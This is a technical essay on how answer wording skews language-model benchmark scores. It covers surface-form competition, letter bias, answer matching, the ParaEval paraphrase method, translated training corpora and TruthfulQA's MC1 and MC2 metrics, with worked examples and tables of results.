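The bound guarantees the ranking of the options but not the winner's probability. In the bath example, "whirlpool bath" is certain to win, but its meaning probability could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.65. A system that abstains below 0.6 might therefore answer or decline, depending on how much of the missing 0.10 belongs to that meaning.

Having the model answer with a letter nearly closes that interval, but it also changes what the probability measures. The probability of "B" after a list of four options is the model's confidence that B is the best of the four. A model that could never name the author of Frankenstein might still pick Mary Shelley confidently because it associates the other names with poetry. Its confidence in that choice is weak evidence of how likely it is to give the right name when a user asks without listing options.

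A model may also favour a letter or a position, whatever answer is there. Suppose a test lists Percy Shelley as A, Mary Shelley as B and Lord Byron as C. Without this bias, the model would give them 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10, but its bias towards the letter A multiplies that option's weight by four. After rescaling, A gets 0.50, B about 0.44 and C about 0.06. PMA is 1, so the bound holds and competition between wordings has no effect, but the model still picks the wrong author. If Mary Shelley is listed as A instead, the model gives her about 0.90. An evaluator can detect this bias by reordering the options, but not from PMA, which would be the same in both cases.

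In *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fitted a statistical model of test-taking to the answers of 189 language models on 31,554 questions. It estimates each language model's preference for particular answer positions separately from its ability. Their full method predicted unseen answers better than methods that record only whether an answer is right or wrong.

Gu and colleagues point out that even an answer letter can take more than one form, because most tokenisers treat a letter at the start of a line and the same letter after a space as different tokens. Their OLMES standard puts a space before each letter in the list of options so that it matches the token the model has to produce.

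### Which formats evaluators use now

The choice of format now depends mainly on the strength of the model. Gu and colleagues compared the cloze and lettered formats on fifteen base models. On ARC-Challenge, the eight weakest models scored near chance with letters but above chance when the evaluator scored the text of the options. The strongest, Meta's Llama3-70B, scored 69.0% with option text and 93.7% with letters. They also tracked a seven-billion-parameter model, OLMo-7B-0424, during training and found that it began to beat chance on lettered MMLU only after about 400 billion tokens, while its cloze score was informative from early on.

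Paraphrase cannot account for all of Llama3-70B's 25-point gap. When the prompt lists the options, a model can compare them and eliminate the bad ones, and an option such as "none of the above" makes no sense when scored alone. Borchmann (2025) argues that ARC-Challenge looks harder than ARC-Easy for modern models mainly because the older set-up prevents direct comparison of the options, and that some researchers switched formats without pointing it out. For example, Gu and colleagues note that published results for Llama-3 8B labelled "25-shot ARC-Challenge" include 60.2% from option text and 78.6% from letters.

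OLMES requires evaluators to run both formats and report the better score. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on a later model family from the Allen Institute for AI, follows this rule, as does *OPEN-1B* (2026), which describes a one-billion-parameter base model. A single average can therefore mix scores from both formats. In Gu and colleagues' results, Llama3-8B's scores on ARC, MMLU and OpenBookQA come from scoring letters, while those on HellaSwag and PIQA come from scoring option text. Even Llama3-70B scored higher on HellaSwag with option text.

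*OPEN-1B* makes an exception for MMLU and uses only answer letters, to save computation. The comparison model, OLMo 2 1B, scored 26.9% after four trillion training tokens, hardly better than guessing. The seven-billion-parameter model had begun to learn the format after a tenth as much training, which suggests that size also matters. For models this small, using letters avoids the paraphrase problem but is almost no use for measuring what they know.

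The widely used benchmarking program lm-evaluation-harness, maintained by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, supports all of these methods. According to its *Concepts & Architecture*, the multiple-choice type computes the log-probability of each option, and a user can switch a task between lettered, cloze and generated answers with a short suffix. EleutherAI's *Multiple Choice Normalization* explains the two accuracy figures the program reports, one from raw probabilities and one from probabilities adjusted for length in bytes. In the cloze format, both figures still depend on a single wording of each option.

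Two recent reports on base models, *Olmo 3* (2025) and *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), give separate averages for multiple-choice questions and for questions that the model answers in its own words. These averages can rank models differently. In *Olmo 3*, Qwen3 8B from Alibaba leads Olmo 3 7B by 12.4 points on science and technical multiple choice but trails it by 1.4 points on generated answers. The two averages use different questions, so the answer format may not explain the difference in ranking.

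Multiple choice is also still common for mainstream models, according to *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025). But a chat model often writes out its reasoning before it chooses, and the evaluator then has to find the choice in the text. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) compared letter probabilities and several ways of extracting an answer with human readers' judgements. It describes a trade-off between strict format instructions, which make the answer easier to extract, and free writing, which helps the model reason.

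Surface-form competition therefore still matters most for small base models, early checkpoints of larger models, and benchmarks such as HellaSwag, where the usual method is to score the option text. It has little direct effect on the score of a strong model that answers with a letter.

### Matching written answers to a reference

Another approach is to hide the options, let the model write an answer, and have a second model decide whether it means the same as the reference answer. "Mary Shelley" and "Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley" then both count as correct. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) call this *answer matching* in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*.

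They tested it with Qwen2.5-7B on hard problems from MATH, where a rule-based checker can tell whether a written answer is right. The table gives each method's agreement with the checker on individual questions, measured by Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

| Method | Agreement with the checker |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3 1.7B | 0.97 |
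| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Model judges each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| Model sees all options and picks one | 0.26 |
| Likelihood of each option's text | 0.07 |

The low agreement for likelihood scoring is poor evidence about paraphrase. It comes from one model on problems that need several steps of work, and scoring the option text gives the model no chance to do that work, as Chandak and colleagues acknowledge. In about 85% of the errors from ordinary multiple choice, by contrast, the model picked the right option but could not produce the answer unaided.

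The options alone can reveal the correct answer. Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It reached 39% accuracy on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 87% on HellaSwag.

For questions with answers in ordinary language, they graded about 800 responses by hand on each of two difficult benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. Recent models used as matchers agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. When the options were removed, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell by more than 20% across models, and the ranking of the models changed. This evaluation cost no more than multiple choice, because models tend to write longer responses when given options.

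The agreement figures apply only to questions that are specific enough to answer without options and have one correct answer. Filtering for such questions left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 of the 198 in GPQA-Diamond, with fewer from law, history and psychology. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could fool the matcher with vague answers or several answers at once.

Answer matching doesn't entirely remove the effect of the split either, because it starts from a single written answer. Suppose a model gives a total probability of 0.60 to answers naming Mary Shelley, divided equally among sentences that begin with "Mary", "It" and "The", and gives 0.40 to "Percy Shelley". If the model always writes the most probable next token, it begins with "Percy", since each of the other openings has only 0.20, and a perfect matcher correctly marks the answer wrong. If it samples its answers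 according to their probabilities, it names Mary Shelley 60% of the time. Estimating that percentage requires repeated samples rather than one matched answer.

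## Scoring several paraphrases of every option

An evaluator can also keep the multiple-choice format, hide the options from the tested model, and score several wordings of each one. Janeiro and colleagues call their version ParaEval. A separate language model, Claude in the main experiments, writes roughly five paraphrases of every option, right or wrong. The evaluator removes duplicates, computes the string probability of each remaining wording, and gives each option the score of its most probable wording.

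In the Frankenstein test, adding the paraphrase "Mary Shelley" would raise the true answer's score from 0.10 to 0.35, above Percy Shelley's 0.20.

Janeiro and colleagues give an example from an ARC-Easy question about ecological relationships. The correct option, "parasite-host", had a log-probability of −4.2 (a probability of about 0.015) and lost to "mutualism" at −3.6 (about 0.027). The paraphrase "parasitism" scored −0.5 (about 0.61). If "parasitism" and "parasite-host" express the same answer here, the listed wording received at most about 2% of that answer's probability.

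The method needs no retraining, but it roughly triples the number of tokens in a test. The running time for a model with eight billion parameters rose from 23 to 55 seconds on eight GPUs.

### The same training text in two languages

To show that wording distorts scores, Janeiro and colleagues needed models with the same knowledge but different habits of phrasing. They had GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, translate a large corpus of English web text into Spanish. They then trained an English and a Spanish model at each of three sizes. The models with one billion parameters (1B) were trained on 60 billion tokens, the 3B models on 80 billion and the 8B models on 120 billion. They gave each language its own tokeniser so that Spanish words would not break into more pieces than English ones.

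Each model was tested in its own language. If both models in a pair learned the same facts, any difference in their scores must come from the measurement.

Much of the difference disappeared before any paraphrasing. The table shows the gap (English accuracy minus Spanish accuracy, in percentage points) for the 1B models on ARC-Easy as the evaluation becomes fairer to Spanish.

| Evaluation | Gap, raw likelihood | Gap, length-normalised |
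|---|---|---|
| English prompt, no worked examples | 5.3 | 5.9 |
| Prompt in the test's language | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| The same, with five worked examples | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| The same, with ParaEval | −0.3 | 2.5 |

Paraphrasing removes the last two points of a five-point gap under raw likelihood, but ParaEval still leaves a gap of 2.5 points under length normalisation. The main results all use raw likelihood, so the claim that the gap vanishes depends partly on that choice.

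The next table gives the main results for prompts with five worked examples. The 1B figures are averages over three training runs, and the larger models had one run each.

| Test | Size | Gap before | Gap after | Change in English score | Change in Spanish score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1B | 2.68 | 0.49 | +0.9 | +3.1 |
| MMLU | 3B | 3.80 | 0.52 | +1.0 | +4.3 |
| MMLU | 8B | 3.40 | 0.40 | +0.9 | +3.9 |
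| ARC-Challenge | 3B | 1.88 | 0.51 | +1.4 | +2.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 8B | 0.80 | 0.50 | +2.3 | +2.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 1B | 2.30 | 0.28 | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| HellaSwag | 1B | 0.82 | −0.16 | −3.1 | −2.1 |
| HellaSwag | 3B | 1.30 | 0.30 | −3.0 | −2.0 |
| HellaSwag | 8B | 1.60 | 0.50 | −3.0 | −1.9 |

On MMLU, the gap closes mainly because the Spanish models gain. On ARC-Easy, it closes mainly because the English model loses. On HellaSwag, both models lose, but the English one loses more.

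### Why some scores fall

Scores can fall because the wrong options also get better wordings. For the 1B English model on ARC-Easy, the best paraphrase raised the log-probability of wrong options by 1.79 on average and that of correct options by 1.50. ParaEval corrected 102 of the model's wrong answers but made 149 correct ones wrong. For the Spanish model, the numbers were almost equal, at 126 and 124.

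Scoring paraphrases turned one of the model's right answers into a wrong one. The correct option, "the direction of the motion", scored −7.2, and none of its paraphrases scored higher. The wrong option "the amount of distance traveled during motion" scored −20.8, but its paraphrase "distance traveled" scored −4.4. Janeiro and colleagues conclude that the English model had been getting some questions right only because the wrong options were clumsily worded.

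That is plausible for ARC-Easy but less so for HellaSwag, because a paraphrase that makes a strange ending sound more natural removes some of the evidence that the ending is wrong.

A noisier test can also narrow a gap simply by pulling every model's score toward chance. This effect is too small to explain the results. On HellaSwag, the 1B English model's margin over guessing shrank by about 16%, which would reduce a gap of 0.82 only to about 0.69.

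The choice of paraphraser matters more. Janeiro and colleagues repeated the tests with paraphrases from GPT-5 and Gemini. On MMLU, all three paraphrasers brought every gap down to 0.5 points or less. On HellaSwag with the 8B model, Claude's paraphrases cut the gap from 1.6 to 0.5, but GPT-5's cut it only to 1.4 and Gemini's only to 1.5, so the HellaSwag result is largely specific to Claude.

More paraphrases reduced the gap further. On ARC-Easy at 1B, it fell from 2.3 points with one wording per option to 0.5 with thirteen. On ARC-Challenge at 8B, however, adding wordings eventually reversed the gap, putting Spanish ahead.

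### Testing the wording without changing the language

Janeiro and colleagues trained another 1B model on English text that they had translated into Spanish and back. They evaluated both English models on the same English tests, which avoided comparing an English test with a Spanish one.

| Test | Scoring | Original English | Back-translated English | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | One wording | 72.3 | 70.0 | 2.3 |
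| ARC-Easy | ParaEval | 70.4 | 70.3 | 0.1 |
| HellaSwag | One wording | 44.5 | 40.1 | 4.4 |
| HellaSwag | ParaEval | 41.5 | 42.7 | −1.3 |

The HellaSwag gap is much larger here than between English and Spanish, which fits the phrasing account. The Spanish model was trained and tested on translated text, while the back-translated model was trained on translated English and tested on ordinary English.

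The control is better evidence than the language comparison, but the final −1.3 suggests that the measurement is imprecise. If the two models know the same things, the back-translated model's 1.3-point lead is measurement error. With Gemini's paraphrases, the original model leads by 0.6 points instead.

### Whether translation preserves knowledge

Both comparisons assume that a model learns the same facts from a text and from its translation. Janeiro and colleagues had three language models rate 500 of the translated documents from 1 to 5. The average scores were 4.51 for meaning, 4.31 for fluency and 4.44 for completeness. These scores are high, but they suggest that some content was lost or garbled.

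Even a faithful translation may be worse training material than native text. Kunz (2026), in *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, trained small models on English text translated from 24 languages. None predicted native English text as well as a model trained on native English. Models tended to predict English better when the translation system handled their source language better, with a correlation of about 0.8 in magnitude. But the translated corpora came from different documents than the native one, so they differed in content as well as style.

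In *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation*, Velasco and Roque (2025) translated English text into Indonesian and Tamil, either directly or after a language model had simplified it, so the content stayed roughly constant. Models trained on the simplified version were worse at predicting native text. This does not show that they knew fewer facts, since unfamiliarity with native phrasing would also make their predictions worse.

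The most direct evidence on facts comes from *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* by Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026). They inserted 36 recent documents into the continued training of OLMo-2 models and kept the number of tokens on each subject equal. In the set-up closest to ordinary pretraining, a 7B model trained repeatedly on the original documents correctly answered 37.2% of multiple-choice questions about stated facts. It scored 37.5% with nine paraphrases mixed in, and 42.3% when textbook chapters, blog posts and question-and-answer pages on the same material replaced the documents.

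So how a fact is presented in training can change how well a model learns it. But the textbook chapters and blog posts also explained the material from new angles. The difference was only 0.3 points for translation, which is closer to paraphrase, and this mildly supports the assumption behind ParaEval.

Loss of variety is a more serious worry. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compared models trained on one repeated statement of a fact with models trained on restatements, questions and implications of it. Accuracy was 26 to 28 points higher under lenient grading than under strict grading after repetition, but only 3 to 4 points higher after varied training. Translation may reduce several phrasings of a fact to one. In Kunz's smaller corpora, the native English text had about 836,000 distinct word forms, while the translated texts had 351,000 to 611,000.

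Translating the test can also produce a false gap. Claude translated most of the benchmarks, but the Spanish MMLU came from Global-MMLU, an existing collection. *Recovered in Translation* (Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev, 2026) reports that Global-MMLU's makers translated questions and answers separately and corrected only about 20% of the machine output by hand. It also reports grammatical mismatches between questions and options in languages such as Ukrainian.

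Errors of this kind can change scores substantially. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.6% in English and 92.4% in Spanish on a mathematics benchmark. Correcting the test data raised the Spanish score to 98.4%, and extracting the answers more accurately raised it to 99.6%, which was also the final English score.

The large Spanish gains on MMLU may therefore come from Claude's paraphrases giving a good option a more familiar wording, or from their fixing a bad translation. The original gap is a measurement error in both cases, but only the first is surface-form competition.

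Small differences between models trained on native and translated text are also sensitive to other evaluation choices. Qian and colleagues ranked six Norwegian 2B models, some trained on native text and some on machine translations, under two reasonable evaluation set-ups. The rankings largely reversed between the two, with the models trained on translations moving from the bottom to the top. The set-ups differed in five respects, including answer format and normalisation, so the reversal may not be due to wording alone.

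### The maximum, the sum and the average

ParaEval's score is still the probability of one string, so the true answer in the Frankenstein test gets 0.35 instead of its meaning probability of 0.70. Dividing each author's best score by the total for all three gives Mary Shelley 0.54, which is also too low. ParaEval may choose the right option, but its score does not measure the model's confidence.

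With $n$ distinct wordings of an answer, $y_1$ to $y_n$, and a meaning probability of $M$, the quantities are related by

$$\max_i P(y_i \mid x) \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x) \;\le\; M$$

The sum gets closer to $M$ as the list of wordings grows. As with PMA, the bound assumes that no wording is the beginning of another. The maximum equals $M$ times the largest wording share, so it ranks options correctly if their best wordings have similar shares. It can rank them incorrectly when one answer has several equally probable wordings. For example, an answer with three wordings at 0.20 each has a maximum of 0.20 and ranks below an answer with a single wording at 0.40, although its sum is 0.60.

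Janeiro and colleagues compared the maximum, the sum and the average log-probability of the paraphrases. The table shows the results on ARC-Easy for the 1B models and on ARC-Challenge for the others.

| Size | Rule | English | Spanish | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Maximum | 70.5 | 70.2 | 0.28 |
| 1B | Sum | 71.2 | 70.6 | 0.58 |
| 1B | Average | 67.2 | 62.4 | 4.84 |
| 3B | Maximum | 48.3 | 47.8 | 0.51 |
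| 3B | Sum | 48.9 | 47.5 | 1.37 |
| 3B | Average | 45.4 | 39.4 | 5.97 |
| 8B | Maximum | 56.7 | 56.2 | 0.50 |
| 8B | Sum | 57.3 | 56.2 | 1.11 |
| 8B | Average | 52.3 | 48.2 | 4.10 |

The average does badly because every awkward paraphrase lowers an option's score. The three wordings of Mary Shelley's name in the Frankenstein table have an average log-probability of −1.58, just above Percy's −1.61. Adding a clumsy fourth wording with a probability of 0.001 would lower her average to −2.91 and put the true answer below Percy, even though the model's belief would be the same.

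The maximum and the sum give similar accuracy because the most probable wording usually accounts for most of the sum. For six wordings, the logarithm of the sum can exceed that of the maximum by at most ln 6, or about 1.8, and the options often differ by more than that. Janeiro and colleagues prefer the maximum because it leaves the smallest gaps. This is a weak reason, since the true size of the gap is in question. The sum has the better theoretical justification, and it was slightly more accurate for English at all three sizes on ARC.

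Both rules also depend on the quality of the paraphrases. In a manual check by the study's own authors, 19 of 20 English paraphrases and all 20 Spanish ones passed. This is a small sample, and some published examples are doubtful. In one Spanish question, the paraphraser shortened "are made of cells" to "cells" and "are made of organs" to "organs", and the model then switched to the wrong answer.

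### Paraphrasing only the correct option

Janeiro and colleagues also ran a version in which only the correct option gets paraphrases. The original wording stays on the list, so the correct option's score can rise but not fall. The wrong options keep their old scores, so accuracy cannot fall either. For the 1B English model, accuracy rose from 72.3% to 79.9% on ARC-Easy and from 33.3% to 62.5% on MMLU.

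Paraphrasing only the correct option raises accuracy even for a model that guesses, so the MMLU figure is not good evidence of hidden knowledge. Suppose a model gives every string a random score. If the correct option has six wordings and each of three wrong options has one, the highest score falls on the correct option six times out of nine, or 67% of the time. Real paraphrases of an option tend to get related scores, so the true rate for guessing is lower, but it could still be far above 25%. When the wrong options got paraphrases too, the 29-point gain on MMLU shrank to less than one point.

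The one-sided test shows that scores are very sensitive to wording, but Janeiro and colleagues treat its result as an upper bound and warn that it inflates accuracy. They put the inflation at 5 to 9 points for models with 70 billion parameters or more, though their detailed results range from 3.4 to 21.6. The 5-to-9-point range roughly fits ARC and HellaSwag, where the average gain is about 5 points in English and 7 in Spanish. On MMLU, the gains are 8.5 to 12.9 points in English and 15.9 to 21.6 in Spanish.

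Even the full method can favour options with more wordings if removing duplicates leaves the options with unequal numbers. A number or a name has fewer distinct paraphrases than a description. If one option kept six wordings and the other three kept two each, a model scoring at random would choose the option with six half the time.

### Larger models

Janeiro and colleagues also applied ParaEval to four open models with 70 to 120 billion parameters. Each cell shows the gap between English and Spanish before and after applying ParaEval.

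| Model | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 70B | 7.3 → 6.3 | 6.1 → 5.0 | 5.0 → 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.4 → 3.1 | 6.9 → 6.0 | 7.3 → 4.1 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 4.0 → 2.7 | 4.7 → 3.4 | 5.0 → 3.2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12.2 → 9.9 | not tested | 7.2 → 6.7 |

The gap narrows in every case, but more than half of it remains. With a larger pool of paraphrases from all three generators, Qwen's gap on ARC-Challenge fell to 1.9 points, while Nemotron's stayed at 2.7. These models did not learn from matched corpora, so the remaining gap could reflect a real difference in knowledge between the languages. Wording still affects large models when an evaluator scores the text of each option rather than its letter.

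### Longer lists of accepted answers

Written answers raise a similar problem when an evaluator grades by *exact match*, which accepts an answer only if it is identical to a listed reference after minor tidying. Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber (2021), in *What's in a Name?*, describe a model that named Apple's chief executive as "Tim Cook" and got no credit because the reference was "Timothy Donald Cook". When they added aliases from databases to the accepted answers, accuracy rose by 4.8 points on the quiz dataset TriviaQA, 1.5 on Natural Questions, which uses real search queries, and 0.7 on SQuAD, whose questions come from Wikipedia passages.

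Si and colleagues acknowledge that a long enough list of aliases would allow any answer. They therefore checked 50 newly accepted answers from each dataset by hand and found at least 47 correct in each set. Expanding only the list of correct answers is less risky here than in multiple choice, because an alias earns credit only if the model writes it.

Exact match can reject most of a model's correct answers. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, graded answers to 301 search questions by hand. OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by human judgement. With 64 worked examples in the prompt, the figures were 33.9% and 75.8%. The examples added 21 points under exact match but only 4 under human judgement, so they seem to have mainly taught the model the expected form of an answer.

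For the ParaEval results on written answers, Janeiro and colleagues expanded the reference lists, chiefly by adding local versions of names and versions with or without articles such as "the". The gap between the 1B models fell from 2.22 points to 0.03 on Natural Questions, but only from 6.12 to 4.36 on TriviaQA. At 8B, the TriviaQA gap fell from 6.12 to 2.20. But the corrected evaluation also added five worked examples, which may account for part of the reduction.

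Janeiro and colleagues attribute the rest of the TriviaQA gap to reference answers that are still missing. As evidence, they report that the gap fell below two points at every size when three language models judged the answers instead.

No list of paraphrases can cover every correct answer. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (2026) distinguishes equivalent answers, which reword the reference answer, from alternative answers, which are correct but mean something different. For example, a model asked to name three cities in Europe could answer correctly without naming any city in the reference answer.

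## What TruthfulQA's multiple-choice scores measure

TruthfulQA tests whether language models repeat popular misconceptions. Unlike most multiple-choice tests, it lists several true answers to each question, and some are near-paraphrases of one another. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote its 817 questions, which span 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. When they asked the largest GPT-3 what happens if you smash a mirror, it answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. They call this an *imitative falsehood*, a false statement that a model gives high probability because people often write it.

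In TruthfulQA's main task, free generation, the model writes a full-sentence answer and a human judge decides whether it is truthful. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" passes. The best model tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant.

Lin and colleagues also define a multiple-choice score, now usually called *MC2*. The evaluator computes the string probability of each reference answer separately, then finds what fraction of the total belongs to the true ones:

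$$\text{MC2} = \frac{\sum_{\text{true answers}} P(y \mid x)}{\sum_{\text{true answers}} P(y \mid x) + \sum_{\text{false answers}} P(y \mid x)}$$

The benchmark score is the average over all questions. The original paper doesn't use the name MC2 or mention MC1, which *LoFiT* (2024) traces to the paper's implementation. MC1 lists one true answer and several false ones, and the model gets a point if the true answer has the highest string probability.

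Later work defines MC2 inconsistently. *TruthFlow* (2025) and *No One Size Fits All* (2026) use the fraction above. *Truth-Aware Context Selection* (2024) instead describes MC2 as the percentage of questions on which the true answers have more total probability than the false ones. In the *truthful qa* documentation of EvalScope, an evaluation tool, MC2 is accuracy on shuffled choices, several of which can be correct. If the true answers to a question have 60% of the listed probability, the question scores 0.60 under the first definition and 1 under the second. MC2 scores from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

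### How the list of answers changes MC2

Suppose TruthfulQA asked who wrote Frankenstein and listed "Percy Shelley" (0.20) and "Lord Byron" (0.10) as the false answers. The table shows how the score changes as the test writer adds wordings of the true answer. The last column gives the score of an uninformed baseline that assigns every listed string the same probability.

| True wordings listed | MC2 | Pass-or-fail version | MC2 with equal probabilities |
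|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley" | 0.10/0.40 = 0.25 | fail | 0.33 |
| The same, plus "Mary Shelley" | 0.45/0.75 = 0.60 | pass | 0.50 |
| The same, plus "It was written by Mary Shelley" | 0.70/1.00 = 0.70 | pass | 0.60 |

The model is the same in every row, but its score almost triples. Some of that rise would occur with any model, because adding true answers to the list also raises the score that guessing would get.

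Let $T$ be the total probability of all wordings of the true answers, and $F$ the total for the false ones. Let $c_T$ and $c_F$ be the fractions of those totals that fall on listed strings. Then

$$\frac{\text{MC2}}{1-\text{MC2}} = \frac{T}{F} \times \frac{c_T}{c_F}$$

MC2 is accurate when the list covers the true and false answers equally well. Leaving out true wordings lowers the score, and leaving out false ones raises it. If 0.05 of the 0.20 probability on Percy Shelley were on an unlisted sentence, the score in the last row would be 0.70/0.95, or 0.74.

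MC2 already partly corrects for surface-form competition because it adds up the probabilities of several wordings of an answer. How well this works depends on the answer lists. For the question "Where is Walt Disney's body?", the listed true answers are that it was cremated, or that it was interred in Forest Lawn Memorial Park, in Glendale, California, or in the U.S. These answers differ more in detail than in phrasing, and all of them begin with "Walt Disney's body was". MC2 doesn't count the probability a model puts on "He was cremated", even if the model would naturally write the answer that way.

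Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they could not list every possible answer. About 80% of the models' written answers that they judged were close in meaning to a reference answer, so the lists seem to cover most of the relevant meanings. However, this figure does not measure how much probability the models assign to the exact strings in the lists.

Adding another wording of an answer often changes the score little, because the probabilities of full sentences can differ by large factors and one or two strings may dominate the sum. Suppose the most probable true answer has a log-probability of −15 and the most probable false one −12. MC2 is then about 0.05. Adding a true paraphrase at −18 barely changes it, but adding one at −11 raises it to 0.73. The effect on a whole benchmark depends on how often the list omits a wording that the model assigns much higher probability than the listed ones.

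### How wording changes MC1

MC1 depends even more on the test writer's choice of wording, because it lists only one true string. The Frankenstein model scores 0 if that string is "Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley" and 1 if it is "Mary Shelley".

Adding paraphrases of a false answer can only make MC1 harder, because each is another string that might score higher than the true answer. Janeiro and colleagues measured this effect on ARC-Easy by paraphrasing only the wrong options, and their 1B English model's accuracy fell by about 12 points. Some MC1 questions have a similar imbalance. For example, the false answers to a question about what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is about include both "smoking weed" and "smoking marijuana".

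MC1 and MC2 can also move in opposite directions. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (Fu, Long et al., 2025) tested DoLa, a decoding method intended to reduce false statements. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, DoLa raised MC2 from 58.7 to 66.5 but lowered MC1 from 38.6 to 37.1, so it looks helpful if only MC2 is reported and slightly harmful if only MC1 is.

However, wording is unlikely to explain all the low scores. In the original study, larger models in the GPT-Neo/J family, an open family similar to GPT-3, did worse than smaller ones. The largest was 12% less truthful than the smallest on multiple choice and 17% less truthful in free generation. Human judges assessed the meaning of the free-generation answers, so those results did not depend on the probability of any reference string. Because truthfulness fell on both tasks, the larger models probably did favour more falsehoods.

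### Paraphrases that reveal the answer

A different problem arises when evaluators show the model all the options and ask it to choose. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025), based on work by Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja, reports that a simple decision tree could theoretically reach 79.6% on multiple-choice TruthfulQA without seeing the questions.

The tree uses two rules. The first eliminates any answer that implies another listed answer, because only one can be correct. If "smoking weed" and "smoking marijuana" are both listed, it eliminates both. The second picks the odd one out, since the false answers often resemble one another. The tree applies whichever rule leaves fewer options, then guesses among them.

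Turner estimated the 79.6% by labelling 256 questions by hand, and later noted that a logical error may have made it slightly too high. In a working version, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro applied both rules without seeing the questions and scored 66.6%. Random guessing would score 22.4%.

These tricks don't work under likelihood scoring, where the evaluator scores each answer without showing the model the others. Repeating a false answer in different words gives the falsehood more chances to get the highest score under likelihood scoring, but it helps a model that sees the whole list rule the falsehood out.

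The name MC1 does not always indicate which format an evaluator used. According to *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, the benchmark creators' response to the critique, the original code compared log-probabilities, but showing the model all the choices later became common. EvalScope presumably does this in what it calls the MC1 format, since it shuffles the choices by default, which would be pointless if the model never saw them together.

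### The binary version

The response introduced a version with one true and one false answer per question. The benchmark's creators chose each false answer by hand to express the relevant misconception and, where possible, to match the true answer in format and length. Neither of Turner's rules helps much with only two options, because there is no odd one out and a true and a false answer should not imply each other.

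They also compared several models' scores on MC1 and on the binary version. The two sets of scores were very highly correlated, and nearly all the models did better on the binary version. They concluded that models had probably not been exploiting the flaw significantly, because the extra options in MC1 would have helped models that did.

The second result is weak evidence because cutting the options to two raises the score for guessing to 50%, so a model could have used the tricks on some MC1 questions and still done better on the binary version. The correlation suggests that the flaw did not greatly change the ranking of the models, although more capable models might be better both at knowing the facts and at spotting the odd one out.

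The true and false answers still differ in ways unrelated to the questions. In the same test that Chandak and colleagues ran on MMLU and HellaSwag, a small model fine-tuned on TruthfulQA's answer choices without the questions picked the true answer 83% of the time. A model can therefore score high without reading the question, though this result does not show that models without such training use the same cues.

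Wording still affects likelihood scoring in the binary format. If the choices are "Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley" and "Percy Shelley", the Frankenstein model still gets the question wrong, because it assigns 0.10 to the first and 0.20 to the second. Matching the answers' lengths helps only partly, since length is a rough guide to how much of an answer's probability goes to a particular wording. Having only one false answer does prevent several paraphrases of a falsehood from competing against a single true string.

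The benchmark's creators intended the model to see both answers and pick one. If it replies with an answer's letter, the two wordings no longer compete for probability, although the model may still favour one letter or position.

### The size of the effect is unmeasured

No published study appears to have rescored TruthfulQA with paraphrased reference answers, so how much wording affects its scores is unknown. Janeiro and colleagues developed ParaEval, a method that scores several paraphrases of every option, but did not test it on TruthfulQA.

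Most existing work on TruthfulQA and paraphrase rewords the questions. In the original study, Lin and colleagues reworded them with a paraphrasing model and edited the results by hand. The models' truthfulness in free generation barely changed. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) trains a model to reword the questions in ways that make other models fail. Neither study tests whether rewording the reference answers would change MC1 or MC2.

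A fairly simple direct test would be to write the same number of paraphrases for every true and false answer, check that each paraphrase keeps the answer's meaning, and recompute both scores. Using equal numbers would leave the MC2 score for guessing unchanged, but the paraphrases might still cover more of the possible wordings for some answers than for others.

### Truthfulness probes and reworded answers

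One study reworded the answers, but it used a *truthfulness probe* instead of string probabilities. A probe is a small classifier trained to tell true answers from false ones using a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A probe's scores for different wordings need not add up to one, so one wording can score high without lowering another's score. But a probe might still learn to recognise the style of true answers.

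Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, trained probes on TruthfulQA answers for 11 models. The probes' AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.97 on questions absent from the training data. To check whether wording mattered, they made five versions each of a true and a false answer to all 817 questions, for a total of 8,170 texts. In the activations of one model, Qwen2-7B, the variance between correct and incorrect answers was about 17 times the variance between versions of the same answer.

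This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the paraphrases were very mild. One of the five versions was the original, and the other four only added a stock opening to it ("The answer is:", "To be precise,", "In other words," or "Simply put,"). The probe also reads the activations at the last token, which is the same in all five versions. Cho and colleagues also measured the variance in a part of the activation space that they had selected for its relation to correctness, and this selection favours a high ratio.

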